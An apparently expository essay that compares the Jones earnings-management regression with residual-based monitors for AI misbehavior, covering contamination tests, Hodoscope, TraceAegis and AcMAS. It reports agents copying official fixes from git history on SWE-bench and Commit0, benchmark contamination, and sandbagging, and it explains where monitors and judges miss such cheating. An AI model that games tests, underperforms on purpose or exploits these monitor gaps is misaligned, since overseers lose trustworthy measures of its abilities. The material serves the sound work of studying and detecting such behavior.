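# Residual-based anomaly detection for AI misbehavior: power and misspecification

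## The Jones model: treating unexplained accruals as a sign of manipulation

Residual-based anomaly detection is a way to look for misconduct that nobody can observe directly. An analyst estimates a statistical model of normal behavior, the fitted norm, from a set of cases called the reference population. The analyst then compares each case with the model's prediction and treats a large gap, or residual, as grounds for suspicion. Some monitors of AI systems now work this way, but accounting researchers have used the method for much longer. They use it because managers sometimes distort the earnings that their companies report, and outsiders see only the published accounts. Their usual tool is a regression that Jennifer Jones published in 1991.

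### Accruals and the room they leave

A firm's earnings can differ from its cash flow in the same period. A firm that sells goods on credit records the revenue when it delivers them, though the customer may not pay until the next year. A firm that buys a machine may pay at once, but it spreads the expense over the machine's life as depreciation. Total accruals are the period's reported earnings minus its cash flow.

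Many accruals depend on managers' estimates. The college textbook chapter *Discuss the Role of Accounting for Receivables in Earnings Management* gives the example of a firm with $450,000 of credit sales, some of which customers will never pay for. If the firm expects to lose 5 percent, it records a bad-debt expense of $22,500. If it expects to lose 4 percent, the expense is $18,000 and earnings before tax are $4,500 higher, even though customers have paid no more. If 5 percent turns out to be right, the firm will have to record the other $4,500 as an expense later, so the manager has moved earnings from one year to another.

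Researchers call this earnings management. Another textbook chapter, *Earnings management*, defines it as managers intervening in the accounting process to get reporting outcomes that benefit them. The term covers fraud, but also many practices that accounting rules permit.

*Estimating discretionary accruals in the cross-section of firms* (Fiechter and Wallmeier, 2026) defines a firm's "true" earnings as the figure that the accounting standards determine or, where the standards leave room for judgment, the figure that a panel of neutral experts would settle on. Normal accruals are true earnings minus cash flow. Discretionary accruals are reported earnings minus true earnings, and the two add up to total accruals. Nobody has the panel's figure, so researchers estimate normal accruals and attribute the remainder to managers' choices, even though it also contains honest accounting errors.

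### Import relief

*Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations* (Jones, 1991) studied managers who had a reason to make their firms look unprofitable. US firms hurt by foreign competition can ask for protection such as tariffs or quotas, and a federal agency, the International Trade Commission (ITC), investigates whether imports have injured their industry. Low profits help the firms' case, so Jones predicted that managers would use accruals to lower reported earnings during the investigation.

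But firms seeking protection are often in real trouble. Falling sales lower accruals without any cheating, since customers owe the firm less at the end of the year. Earlier methods did not account for this. DeAngelo (1986) took last year's accruals as the normal level, and Healy (1985) took the average of several past years. Jones instead estimated what each firm's accruals should have been given the change in economic conditions, then tested across firms whether the remainder, called discretionary accruals, was unusually low. In the year that the ITC completed its investigation, discretionary accruals reduced income by more than expected.

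The sample was small, and the conclusion holds only if the model had removed the effects of hard times. Later work in a similar setting is consistent with that conclusion. Godsell, Welker and Zhang (2017), in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, found income-decreasing accruals among firms in European Union trade cases, but less of this at firms that were also raising debt or equity and so had a reason to impress investors. They concluded that current methods can detect accrual manipulation when researchers can clearly identify the incentive, which is a narrower claim than that the methods work in general. The method still spread widely, with 1,859 citations of Jones listed in EconPapers, an index of economics research.

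### The equation

Bartov, Gul and Tsui (2000), in *Discretionary-Accruals Models and Audit Qualifications*, write the Jones regression for a firm in year t as follows:

TAₜ / Aₜ₋₁ = α₁ (1 / Aₜ₋₁) + α₂ (ΔREVₜ / Aₜ₋₁) + α₃ (PPEₜ / Aₜ₋₁) + εₜ

TAₜ is total accruals. Bartov and colleagues compute it from the balance sheet, as the change in current assets other than cash, minus the change in current liabilities other than debt, minus depreciation. Aₜ₋₁ is total assets at the end of the previous year, and dividing by it puts large and small firms on one scale. The term 1 / Aₜ₋₁ appears because the researcher divides the whole equation by assets, including its constant.

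ΔREVₜ is the change in revenue since the previous year. *Performance Matched Discretionary Accrual Measures* (Kothari, Leone and Wasley, 2002) uses a simple model to show why sales growth produces accruals. If a fixed share of each year's sales is still unpaid at year-end, the resulting accruals equal that share times the change in sales. With a share of 20 percent and a $50 million rise in sales, customers owe the firm $10 million more than a year earlier, and that $10 million is in earnings but not yet in cash.

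PPEₜ is gross property, plant and equipment, the original cost of the firm's buildings and machines. These depreciate every year, and depreciation is an expense that involves no payment, so α₃ is normally negative. The residual, εₜ, is the part of accruals not explained by growth or plant.

The researcher estimates the three coefficients by ordinary least squares over an estimation period, a run of years with no particular reason for suspicion. Bartov and colleagues used the eight years before the year being tested. The test period is usually a single year in which managers had a motive to manipulate earnings. The researcher puts that year's revenue change, plant and opening assets into the equation with the estimated coefficients to predict normal accruals. Discretionary accruals are estimated as observed accruals minus predicted accruals. This procedure assumes that managers did not systematically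 manipulate earnings during the estimation period, because any such manipulation would be included in the estimate of normal accruals.

Another weakness of the equation is that it treats revenue as an innocent explanation for accruals, although managers can manipulate revenue. In 1993, less than two weeks before the year closed, the contact lens division of the US company Bausch and Lomb shipped large quantities of lenses to its distributors, granted some of them unauthorized rights of return, and booked the shipments as sales. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose findings *Earnings management* reproduces, the company improperly recognized $42.1 million of revenue and overstated its net income by at least $17.6 million, or 11 percent. Premature sales like these raise both accruals and ΔREV, so the equation predicts higher accruals and treats part of the manipulation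 as normal.

Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney (1995) proposed a repair, known as the modified Jones model. It takes the change in receivables, ΔRECₜ, out of the change in revenue when predicting normal accruals (NDAₜ) for the test year:

NDAₜ = α₁ (1 / Aₜ₋₁) + α₂ [(ΔREVₜ − ΔRECₜ) / Aₜ₋₁] + α₃ (PPEₜ / Aₜ₋₁)

Growth in unpaid sales no longer counts as an explanation for accruals. The coefficients still come from the original equation because the researcher assumes that revenue was not manipulated during the estimation period. But this change also produces a larger residual for a firm that legitimately starts giving its customers longer to pay.

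### One firm, with invented numbers

An invented firm has $1,000 million of assets at the start of the test year. Fitting the model to its earlier years gives coefficients of 2, 0.10 and −0.06 (with money in millions). During the test year its revenue grows by $200 million, and its plant cost $500 million. Its customers owe it $80 million more than a year before, it owes its suppliers $18 million more, and depreciation is $40 million. Total accruals are therefore 80 − 18 − 40 = $22 million, or 0.022 of starting assets.

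| Share of opening assets (invented figures) | Jones | Modified Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse assets: 2 × 1/1,000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Revenue: 0.10 × 200/1,000, or 0.10 × (200 − 80)/1,000 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Plant: −0.06 × 500/1,000 | −0.030 | −0.030 |
| Predicted accruals | −0.008 | −0.016 |
| Observed accruals | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Residual | 0.030 | 0.038 |

The Jones model leaves $30 million of accruals unexplained, and the modified version leaves $38 million. Neither figure is strong evidence that anybody cheated. *Earnings management* examined a random sample of 1,000 US firms and found that the median standard error of a single firm's Jones residual was about 7 percent of assets. A residual of 3 percent is therefore less than half a standard error from zero for a typical firm.

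### The firm's own past or its industry

Jones fitted the equation for normal accruals to each firm's own history. A few years later, researchers took up the alternative of fitting the same equation to all firms in the same industry and year, so that the coefficients describe an industry-year rather than a firm.

Each version needs an assumption that will fail for some firms. As Bartov and colleagues explain, the historical version requires a firm's operating cycle (roughly, the time from buying supplies to collecting from customers) to stay the same from the estimation years through the test year. It also excludes firms that are too young or did not survive long enough. Using more years of data makes the estimates more precise, but it also makes it more likely that the business changed during that period. The industry version can handle a firm that has just gone public, but it requires all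 firms in an industry to have similar operating cycles.

Bartov and colleagues compared the two versions on 166 firms whose auditors had issued qualified opinions, which express reservations about the accounts, and 166 similar firms with clean reports. In simple comparisons, the residuals from both versions differed between the two groups. When the comparison controlled for earnings performance and the auditors' risk of being sued, only the industry version's residuals still differed. A qualified opinion is indirect evidence of manipulation, so this result is not conclusive, but fitting across firms has since become standard practice. Researchers still disagree about what else belongs in the equation. Fiechter and Wallmeier cite a count of 93 earnings management studies in leading journals from 2016 to 2020, in which 26 used the modified Jones model, 26 added cash flow variables and 42 added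 a control for profitability.

The industry version can miss manipulation when firms in an industry share an incentive, as they do with import relief. Tariffs protect a whole industry, so every firm in it has some reason to report low earnings in the same year. If they all do, low accruals become normal for that industry and year, and no firm's accruals look unusual.

### From residuals to a test

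Because one firm's residual is so noisy, researchers usually compare groups. McNichols and Wilson (1988) set out the standard form of the comparison. They studied a single accrual, the provision for bad debts, modeled what it would be without manipulation, and divided their sample according to where managers had a motive to misreport. The regression is:

DA = α + β PART + ε

DA is discretionary accruals. PART equals 1 for cases with a motive and 0 for the rest, so β is the average difference in DA between the two groups. In Jones's setting, PART would be 1 for the investigation year, and the hypothesis predicts a negative β. Averaging tends to cancel random noise but not a shift in the same direction across cases.

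The researcher has to know the direction of the manipulation in advance. Healy (1985) pointed out that bonus plans can give managers reason to raise earnings in some situations and lower them in others. If the researcher puts both kinds of case into one group, β may be near zero even if all the managers are manipulating earnings.

McNichols and Wilson described this as the regression they would run if discretionary accruals (DA) were observable. In practice, DA is the residual from a fitted model of normal accruals, so it includes all of that model's errors. These errors only add noise if they are similar on both sides of the partition, but if they run in one direction among the firms with a motive to manipulate, they bias β and make firms appear to have manipulated accruals when they haven't.

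Suppose a researcher runs such a test on many groups of firms seeking import relief, and no manager in any of them has manipulated anything. At the usual 5 percent threshold, the test should flag about 5 groups in 100 by chance. The share of innocent cases that a test flags is its false-positive rate, or Type I error rate, and a test is well specified if this share is no higher than its stated error rate. Misspecification is a fault in the fitted norm that makes innocent cases deviate from it systematically. For example, if falling sales depress accruals by more than the equation allows for, the test might flag 30 groups in 100, and each flag would look like evidence of manipulation.

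Underestimating the error margin can also inflate the false positive rate. When *Earnings management* applied tests at the 5 percent level to randomly chosen firms and years, the Jones model flagged 7.8 percent for unusually high accruals and 9.4 percent for unusually low ones. This may be because the simple form of the test does not account for the greater uncertainty of predicting a new year than of fitting the old ones.

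Suppose instead that the managers in every group have lowered earnings by 2 percent of assets. The proportion of groups that the test flags is its power against a manipulation of that size. Power depends on the size of the manipulation, so a test that reliably finds manipulations of 10 percent may be nearly useless against one of 0.7 percent, which was about the size of Bausch and Lomb's overstatement relative to its total assets, based on the next year's balance sheet. A low false-positive rate does not imply high power, since a test that never flags anyone has a false-positive rate of zero and no power. Researchers later measured both properties by adding manipulations of known size to real accounts.

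These properties matter more when someone acts on the flags. In *Risk Modeling at the SEC*, Lewis (2012), then the agency's chief economist, described a screening model it was building. The model extended the Jones approach with further indicators, such as changes of auditor, and compared each firm with its peers. Staff could use the results to review filings, prepare examinations and weigh tips. Lewis warned that a false positive burdens both the firm wrongly singled out and the staff who investigate it, and he denied that the model could "detect fraud".

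The same procedure applies to an AI system. A developer records the system's behavior in sessions that nobody suspects, and fits a norm that predicts some measure of it, such as a test score or the number of files opened, from the type and difficulty of the task. The developer then subtracts the prediction from the observed value in each new session and flags the session if the difference is large. The reference population can be the same system's earlier sessions or other systems' attempts at the same task, just as an accounting researcher can use a firm's past or its industry. PART marks the sessions in which misbehavior would benefit the system, such as a capability evaluation in which a high score would lead to restrictions on it. Deliberate underperformance in such an evaluation, known as sandbagging, would closely resemble the understated earnings that Jones looked for in firms under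 investigation by the ITC.

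## How monitors of AI systems define normal behavior

Developers can look for misbehavior without a model of normal behavior. They can write rules, such as one that stops an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) from opening a password file. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) argue in *TraceAegis* that trying to write a complete set of rules takes a lot of manual work and still leaves gaps for attackers. Developers can also use an AI judge, a second language model that reads a record of the agent's actions and rates how suspicious they look. A judge is more flexible than a rule, but it may miss a trick that nobody has described to it.

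*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair faults in real software. One agent ran git log, which lists past changes to a project. Because of a mistake in the test's setup, the list included the official repair, and the agent looked it up instead of working one out. Zhong and colleagues showed the command to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, which described it as "a routine investigation step". When they added a description of the trick, the model flagged the command. This is only one command and one judge, and git log is in fact routine in most programming work, so a rule against it would flag many honest agents.

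A monitor with a fitted norm can flag an offense that nobody named in advance. For example, it could compare how often different agents read a project's history and flag one that reads it far more often than the rest. The monitor needs a reference population whose behavior the developer is willing to call normal. Such monitors differ in what they predict, what information they use, and whose behavior defines the norm.

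### Scores predicted from other scores

The closest counterpart to the Jones model is a test for inflated benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well because it has memorized the answers. This problem, called contamination, can be unintentional, but it inflates scores much as earnings management can inflate profits.

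*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination by its effect on benchmark scores. Under this definition, a model is contaminated if it scores significantly higher on a benchmark than its score on a similar benchmark would predict. An outsider can check this without seeing the training data, much as an accounting researcher works from published accounts.

The test uses 20 reference models from established developers, including Meta, Microsoft and Google, plus a hypothetical model that guesses at random. This hypothetical model cannot be contaminated, and it extends the norm down to very low scores.

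The test also needs a reference benchmark that resembles the original. Dekoninck and colleagues used three kinds:

- A rephrased version of the original questions, which shows whether a model has memorized their wording.
- New questions in the same style, written by a language model, which show whether it has memorized the particular questions.
- An existing benchmark on the same subject, which shows whether its skill is limited to one benchmark.

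Two benchmarks are rarely equally hard, even when one is a paraphrase of the other. Xiao and Cheng (2026) reanalyzed the data from this work in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, uncontaminated models scored about 21 points higher on the original questions than on the paraphrases, because the rewording had made the questions harder. Treating the difference between the two scores as evidence of contamination would have wrongly flagged all these models.

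Dekoninck and colleagues therefore estimate a difficulty-correction curve. They sort the reference models' scores on each benchmark separately, and pair the lowest score on one with the lowest on the other, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. They then fit a smooth curve, called a smoothing spline, through these pairs. In symbols, the curve estimates

H(x) = F⁻¹(F_ref(x))

Here F_ref(x) is the share of reference models that score x or less on the reference benchmark, and F⁻¹ converts that share back into a score on the original benchmark. If a model would rank in the middle of the reference models on one benchmark, the curve predicts a middling score on the other.

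The residual, δ, is the model's actual score on the original benchmark, S, minus the prediction from its score on the reference benchmark, S_ref:

δ = S − H(S_ref)

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60 percent on the reference benchmark. The original benchmark is harder, so the curve predicts a score of 37 percent there. The model scores 72 percent, a residual of 35 percentage points.

The researchers use bootstrapping to test whether chance could explain a residual. They randomly draw a new set of reference models from the original set, allowing repeats, and do the same with the questions. Then they refit the curve and recalculate the residual. They repeat this many times, and the spread of the results indicates how much the residual depends on the particular models and questions. The process also gives a p-value, the probability of a residual at least this large if the model were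 clean. In the illustration, the p-value is 0.01 percent.

This is very close to a Jones model fitted to an industry. The reference models correspond to the other firms, the score on the reference benchmark to revenue growth and plant, the curve to the regression, and δ to discretionary accruals. But Dekoninck and colleagues can test one model at a time instead of comparing groups, because a benchmark score already averages up to 2,000 questions. They look only for scores that are too high. The same calculation could be used to look for sandbagging, where the suspicious residual would be negative.

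#### How well the test works

Dekoninck and colleagues checked the test with seeded manipulations, which are manipulations of known size inserted on purpose. They trained 70 copies of two small models on benchmark questions, varying the settings, and discarded 9 whose training had gone wrong. This left 46 copies trained on the actual questions and 15 trained on rephrased ones. With a rephrased benchmark as the reference, the test detected 89.1 percent of the 46. With new questions as the reference, it detected 98.4 percent of all 61. The best rival method detected 84.8 and 70.5 percent, respectively, even though the researchers had tuned it on clean questions that a real auditor would not have.

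The estimated sizes were also accurate. Each model had trained on only half of a benchmark, so its advantage on that half over the other half gave the true effect. The estimates explained 94 percent of the variation in that effect. But many of the effects were very large. One model gained 79 points on GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems. When the test used new questions, it missed only one model, which had gained only about 5 points, so the detection rates may not hold for mild contamination.

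The evidence on false positives is weaker, because it comes from simulations. The researchers simulated clean models 1,000 times in each of several scenarios, and the test's p-values behaved as they should. But they had designed the scenarios to make simpler tests fail, and their simulated models were equally good at both benchmarks, apart from some random noise. Real models can differ more systematically. When the researchers used MathQA, a multiple-choice math test, to predict scores on GSM8k, Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 39 points above the prediction. They doubted that this was memorization. GSM8k lets a model write out its reasoning, while their MathQA setup required an immediate answer, and Phi-2 was a small model trained with an emphasis on reasoning. Accounting researchers would call the fitted norm misspecified for this kind of model.

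#### Contamination that the norm absorbs

Comparing a model's accuracy on a benchmark with its accuracy on a rephrased version can understate contamination, because a model that has memorized a question may also do better on a paraphrase of it. Inflated revenue hides part of a manipulation from the Jones model in a similar way. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) measured this by leaking questions to four models during training. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen, so a comparison between the two would show only 6 points of the increase. The paper estimated that such a comparison would miss 76 percent of the effect of the leak, with a wide interval of 50 to 113 percent.

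Comparing a model's scores on original and paraphrased questions can fail to detect contamination if the model trained on paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng found that, after correcting for difficulty, such models scored 9 points lower on the original wording than on the paraphrases, so they appeared uncontaminated. Comparing the paraphrases with entirely new questions revealed the contamination, with a gap of 33 points.

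New questions are therefore a better reference benchmark than rephrased ones, for much the same reason that the modified Jones model removes credit sales from revenue growth. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the estimated effect was on average 2.28 times as large with new questions as with rephrased ones, among the GSM8k models they had identified using the rephrased benchmark.

If the reference models are all contaminated, meaning they have memorized part of a benchmark, the curve predicts inflated scores and another model with the same advantage looks normal. Dekoninck and colleagues tried to limit this by testing each reference model against the others. Using new questions as the reference benchmark, they found five scores that were suspiciously high, by 3 to 8 points. They removed one model, Mistral-7b-v0.1, but kept two Llama models that they thought were probably contaminated, to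 avoid raising the false-positive rate for other models. Keeping them is reasonable if false accusations are the main worry, but it makes the test less sensitive.

They also point out that relative scores are enough for choosing between models. Xiao and Cheng found that 47 public models ranked in almost the same order on paraphrased questions as on the originals, with a rank correlation of 0.997, or 0.972 when the questions were new. Xiao and Cheng concluded that contamination among these models was mostly uniform. But a ranking cannot show how much all the scores are inflated, which matters for judging what a model can actually do.

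#### From whole benchmarks to single questions

A more recent method predicts the answer to each question. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, fitted a norm to 18 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on tests of coding, math and general knowledge. The norm comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that designers of school examinations use. The probability that model i answers question q correctly is

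p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its sharpness, or how quickly the chance of success rises with ability. The method estimates all of these together from the models' answers, along with ratings of their responses to open-ended requests. The residual for one answer is

r = (y − p) / √(p(1 − p))

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) Suppose that a weak model has a 5 percent chance of solving a hard problem and solves it. The residual is 0.95 / 0.218, or about 4.4. If a strong model had an 80 percent chance and succeeded, the residual would be only 0.5, even if it had memorized the answer.

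Li and colleagues tested the method by changing wrong answers to correct ones in their data. When they fitted the norm to the original data, the residuals identified the changed answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.995. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. When they fitted the norm to the altered data, detection was better than chance but clearly worse than with the original data, because the false successes had raised the estimates of the models' abilities. Jones's method likewise assumes that the estimation period is free of manipulation.

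Li and colleagues' test was close to the easiest possible, because they altered only weak models' answers to hard questions, where a success produces the largest residual. A leading model that had memorized questions it could probably have solved anyway would be much harder to catch.

### Differences between groups of action logs

An agent's log shows how it got its score, but the log may contain thousands of actions, and a reviewer may not know which ones matter. Hodoscope, a tool by Zhong and colleagues, compares logs between groups, which can be different models on the same tasks or one model on different tasks. It then directs the reviewer to whatever one group does unusually often.

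A language model first summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent reason. It leaves out the names of files and projects so that the same kind of action, such as searching for a function, looks the same in any program. Otherwise the tool would tend to group actions by project, when the reviewer wants to know what kind of action each one is.

An embedding model then turns each summary into a long list of numbers, such that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. Another program reduces these lists to points on a two-dimensional map, where similar actions lie close together. The tool estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map. With K groups, it calculates the density difference for group g at point p as

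Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [sum of f_h(p) over the other groups h] / (K − 1)

where f_g is the density of group g. The average density of the other groups serves as the fitted norm, and Δ is the residual. The calculation resembles the comparison that McNichols and Wilson made between firms with and without a motive to manipulate. But accounting researchers choose one measure and one direction in advance, while Hodoscope covers every kind of action in the logs.

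The reviewer can explore the map, which shows areas with a high Δ in red, or read the actions in an order that the tool suggests. The tool starts with a high-Δ action, then favors other high-Δ actions that lie far from those already picked, so that the reviewer doesn't have to read many similar actions.

#### A flaw in Commit0

Zhong and colleagues used the tool to compare 15 models on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents have to rewrite code that was removed from existing software. MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of actions that read the project's history. The researchers read some of these actions and saw that the agent was finding the original code in old versions of the project and copying it. The benchmark's builders had forgotten to delete the history.

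The researchers told the maintainers, who removed the history and ran the tests again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent, and four other models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, each lost about 12.5 points. These lower scores are much better evidence than the cluster because they were measured when copying was no longer possible. They also suggest that some of the comparison models had been copying too. MiniMax-M2.5 stood out because it copied more often, and if all 15 models had copied equally often, the comparison would have shown no difference.

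Zhong and colleagues measured how much work the tool saves by counting how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching a confirmed case of misbehavior. They used Commit0 and two datasets with known problems. One came from SWE-bench, where the model iQuest-Coder had used the git log trick. For the other, they compared GPT-5's actions on ImpossibleBench coding tasks, which are impossible to pass without cheating, with its actions on the ordinary versions.

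| Average position of the first confirmed case | Commit0 | SWE-bench | ImpossibleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested order | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Suggested order without comparing groups | 1 | 4 | 62 |
| Random order | 6 | 29 | 91 |

The suggested order reduced the reviewer's work by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. On two of the three datasets, however, the tool did about as well without comparing the groups, by favoring the kinds of action that were common in the group under review. The comparison made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where 1.1 percent of the actions were confirmed cheating. Every dataset contained misbehavior, so the experiment does not show how much time a reviewer would spend on groups that had done nothing wrong.

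#### Distinctive does not mean guilty

Zhong and colleagues' tool identifies distinctive actions, and a person decides whether they are misbehavior. A model may simply prefer another way of debugging, or a different task may call for different actions. For this reason, the researchers do not report a false-positive rate, and they describe the density difference as a visual guide, not a statistical test. Accounting researchers make a stronger claim when they call a residual "discretionary accruals", because they are attributing it to managers' choices.

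Once a reviewer has found a new kind of misbehavior, an AI judge can look for more of it. The researchers added six examples from ImpossibleBench to a judge's instructions, which already said that changing the tests was cheating. With the examples, the AUROC of GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, rose from 0.619 to 0.684, while that of GPT-5.4-mini, a strong judge, fell from 0.967 to 0.926. A strong judge may therefore need little help with misbehavior that its instructions already describe. Comparing groups is more useful when nobody knows yet what to describe.

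### Norms for single agents

Security researchers have built monitors that check one agent at a time, mainly to catch outsiders who take control of it, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads. TraceAegis, by Liu and colleagues, learns the order in which an agent normally calls its tools and under what conditions. For example, an agent that directs patients to hospital departments might always look up their symptoms first. The monitor flags a new sequence if it contains an unfamiliar order of calls, or if a familiar order does not fit the circumstances, such as when the agent sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist. In the hospital scenario, with DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying model, TraceAegis detected 96.3 percent of abnormal sequences, while DeepSeek-V3 as a plain AI judge detected 77.7 percent. In a test at a technology company, TraceAegis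 caught 132 of 140 sequences that testers had tampered with. The researchers had constructed the anomalies to break either the usual order or the usual conditions, which are the two things the monitor checks.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, monitor groups of cooperating AI agents by examining the numbers each agent's language model computes internally as it writes a response. They average these numbers over normal runs and flag any agent whose numbers are too far from the average. Although the average comes only from normal runs, the researchers needed known attacks to set the cutoff. Their monitor, AcMAS, detected 92 to 95 percent of compromised agents and flagged 4 to 7 percent of uncompromised ones. These results depended heavily on which normal runs were used for the average. When the researchers applied an average from agents answering common-sense questions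 to agents using tools, the monitor flagged every uncompromised agent. The false-positive rate fell to 7 percent only after they added 300 normal runs of the new task to the original 100.

For all of these monitors, as for the Jones model, "normal" means typical of a particular reference population:

| Monitor | What it predicts | From what | Reference population | What it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
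| Jones model, industry version | A firm's accruals | Revenue growth and plant | Firms in the same industry and year | Unusually high or low accruals |
| ConStat, by Dekoninck and colleagues | A model's score on a benchmark | Its score on a similar benchmark | 20 other models and a random guesser | A score well above the prediction |
| DualEval, by Li and colleagues | Whether a model answers a question correctly | The model's ability and the question's difficulty and sharpness | The answers of 18 models | An unexpected success or failure |
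| Hodoscope, by Zhong and colleagues | How common each kind of action is in a group | How common it is in other groups | Other models, or the same model on other tasks | Unusually common actions, for a person to review |
| TraceAegis, by Liu and colleagues | The order and conditions of tool calls | Patterns in earlier sequences | Normal runs of the same agent | An unfamiliar order or an unmet condition |
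| AcMAS, by Xu and colleagues | An agent's internal activity | The average over normal runs | Normal runs with the same underlying model | Activity too far from the average |

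## What a deviation can and cannot mean

A flag from any of these monitors means that a case is unlike its reference population. People who act on the flag usually want to know whether somebody cheated, and saying that somebody did is a much stronger claim.

### Unusual, chosen, self-serving, misleading

A residual measures only how unusual a case is, meaning how far it lies from the fitted norm. It does not measure whether the behavior was chosen, self-serving, or intended to mislead. Behavior is chosen if whoever produced it could have done something else. For example, a manager chooses an estimate of bad debts, but not a customer's bankruptcy. A choice is self-serving if people make it for their own benefit, and it is intended to mislead if they make it to give somebody a false belief.

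*Connecting earnings management to the real World* (Brennan, 2021) collects a wide range of definitions from accounting. "Accounting choice" covers any decision whose main purpose is to influence the output of the accounting system. Schipper (1989) defined earnings management as purposeful intervention for private gain. Healy and Wahlen (1999) included misleading stakeholders about the firm's performance, and Beneish (1999) reserved "manipulation" for breaking accounting rules. Most of these definitions mention a purpose, but Brennan points out that researchers cannot observe what managers intend.

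Intent is no easier to observe in an AI system, but we can still ask what caused the system's behavior. Strategic manipulation is behavior a system chooses because it will mislead whoever is measuring or overseeing the system. If a model's low score on a test is strategic, the score should rise once a low score no longer misleads anyone. Checking this requires an experiment, because a single low score could be strategic or not.

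### What a residual contains

Let y be the observed quantity, such as a firm's accruals. Let g(x) be its normal level given the causes x that the model includes, and h the effect of normal causes that the model leaves out. Manipulation adds m, and chance adds u:

y = g(x) + h + m + u

The analyst doesn't know g and has to use an estimate, ĝ. The residual is therefore

r = y − ĝ(x) = m + h + [g(x) − ĝ(x)] + u

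or manipulation, plus omitted causes, plus estimation error, plus chance. The analyst sees only the total. The invented firm that had a Jones residual of $30 million might have inflated its accruals by $30 million. Or a large new customer that pays late might have added $25 million and errors in the coefficients $10 million, while chance took away $5 million. The firm might even have inflated accruals by $50 million while the other terms hid $20 million of it.

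Larger samples reduce only some of these terms. Suppose that chance and estimation error give each firm's residual a standard error of 7 percent of assets, and that these errors are independent. The standard error of the average is then 0.7 percent for 100 firms and 0.07 percent for 10,000. But if an omitted cause adds 2 percent to the residual of every firm under suspicion, it adds 2 percent to the average in a sample of any size, so a larger sample makes a false positive more likely.

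Manipulation may be only a small part of accruals. Tuck School of Business' *Should We Be Afraid of Accruals?* describes a study in which Lewellen and Resutek used US data from 1970 to 2012 to project firms' performance up to seven years ahead. On average, only about 4 cents of each extra $1 of accruals might have been earnings management. The other 96 cents were inconsistent with it.

### Four premises

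An argument from a residual to manipulation needs four premises:

1. A stable norm exists.
2. The fitted model captures that norm.
3. Manipulation moves the measured quantity.
4. Nothing innocent moves it as much in the flagged cases.

There is no stable norm if normal behavior changes between the estimation period and the test. For example, an update may change which tools an AI agent uses, so that last month's sessions no longer describe it. Normal behavior may also be a range instead of a single level. UK law requires accounts to give a "true and fair view", and auditing guidance that Brennan quotes accepts that a firm can meet this standard with accounts prepared in different ways. Two honest accountants could therefore report different accruals for the same firm.

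Even if the norm is stable, the model used to estimate it may include the wrong variables or assume the wrong functional form. Breuer and Schütt (2021) say that a key challenge in detecting manipulation is researchers' uncertainty about what determines normal accruals. They show how to average over several candidate models instead of relying on one.

Some manipulation does not change the measured quantity. Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025), in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*, give the example of a firm that normally has sales of $100, expenses of $60 and income of $40. One year its sales drop to $90. Its managers can keep income at $40 by understating bad debts by $10, which raises accruals by $10 and lowers the next year's income to $30. They can also keep it at $40 by cutting $10 of spending on things like advertising, which is called real earnings management.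 This saves cash and does not change accruals, so a Jones model cannot detect it, but lost sales reduce the next year's income to $25. Although real earnings management costs the firm more, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications*, found that the managers they surveyed preferred such actions to accounting choices that the rules allow. Similarly, a monitor that counts the files an AI agent opens will miss an agent that cheats without opening any.

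The last premise can fail even when the model is right on average, if it predicts badly for firms in trouble and those are the firms under suspicion. *Accounting Research's "Flat Earth" Problem* (Cready, 2022) argues more generally that a significance test examines the hypothesis of interest together with every assumption behind the measurement. A low p-value can therefore mean that managers manipulated earnings or that one of the assumptions was false.

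### Hard cases

The Jones equation assumes that accruals rise linearly with sales, so a firm whose sales double can have a large residual even if nobody manipulated its accruals. Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh, in *The effects of firm growth*, found that the relationship between accruals and growth is curved, which produces too many false positives in samples with many fast-growing firms.

Suppose that a manager learns that a struggling customer has just secured a rescue loan, and lowers the estimate of bad debts before the news is public. This residual results from a choice that may even raise the manager's bonus, but the choice also makes the accounts more accurate. *Earnings management* cites Beaver (1998) as saying that managers can use their discretion over earnings to reveal private information to investors. A norm fitted to public data cannot distinguish such a manager from one who is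 hiding losses, because the data don't include that private information. Beneish (2001), quoted by Brennan, says that much earlier research assumed managers were acting opportunistically and did not test the alternative.

A capable AI agent can create the same difficulty. Suppose a developer's model predicts that an agent will open 40 files to repair a fault. The agent opens only two because it recognizes that a newer version of a software library fixes the fault, and it installs that version. An agent that copied the official repair from the project's history might also open two files. The two cases differ in whether the task allowed the method, which can't be determined from the file count. If the reference population consists of weaker agents, legitimate shortcuts will become more common among the flagged cases as agents improve.

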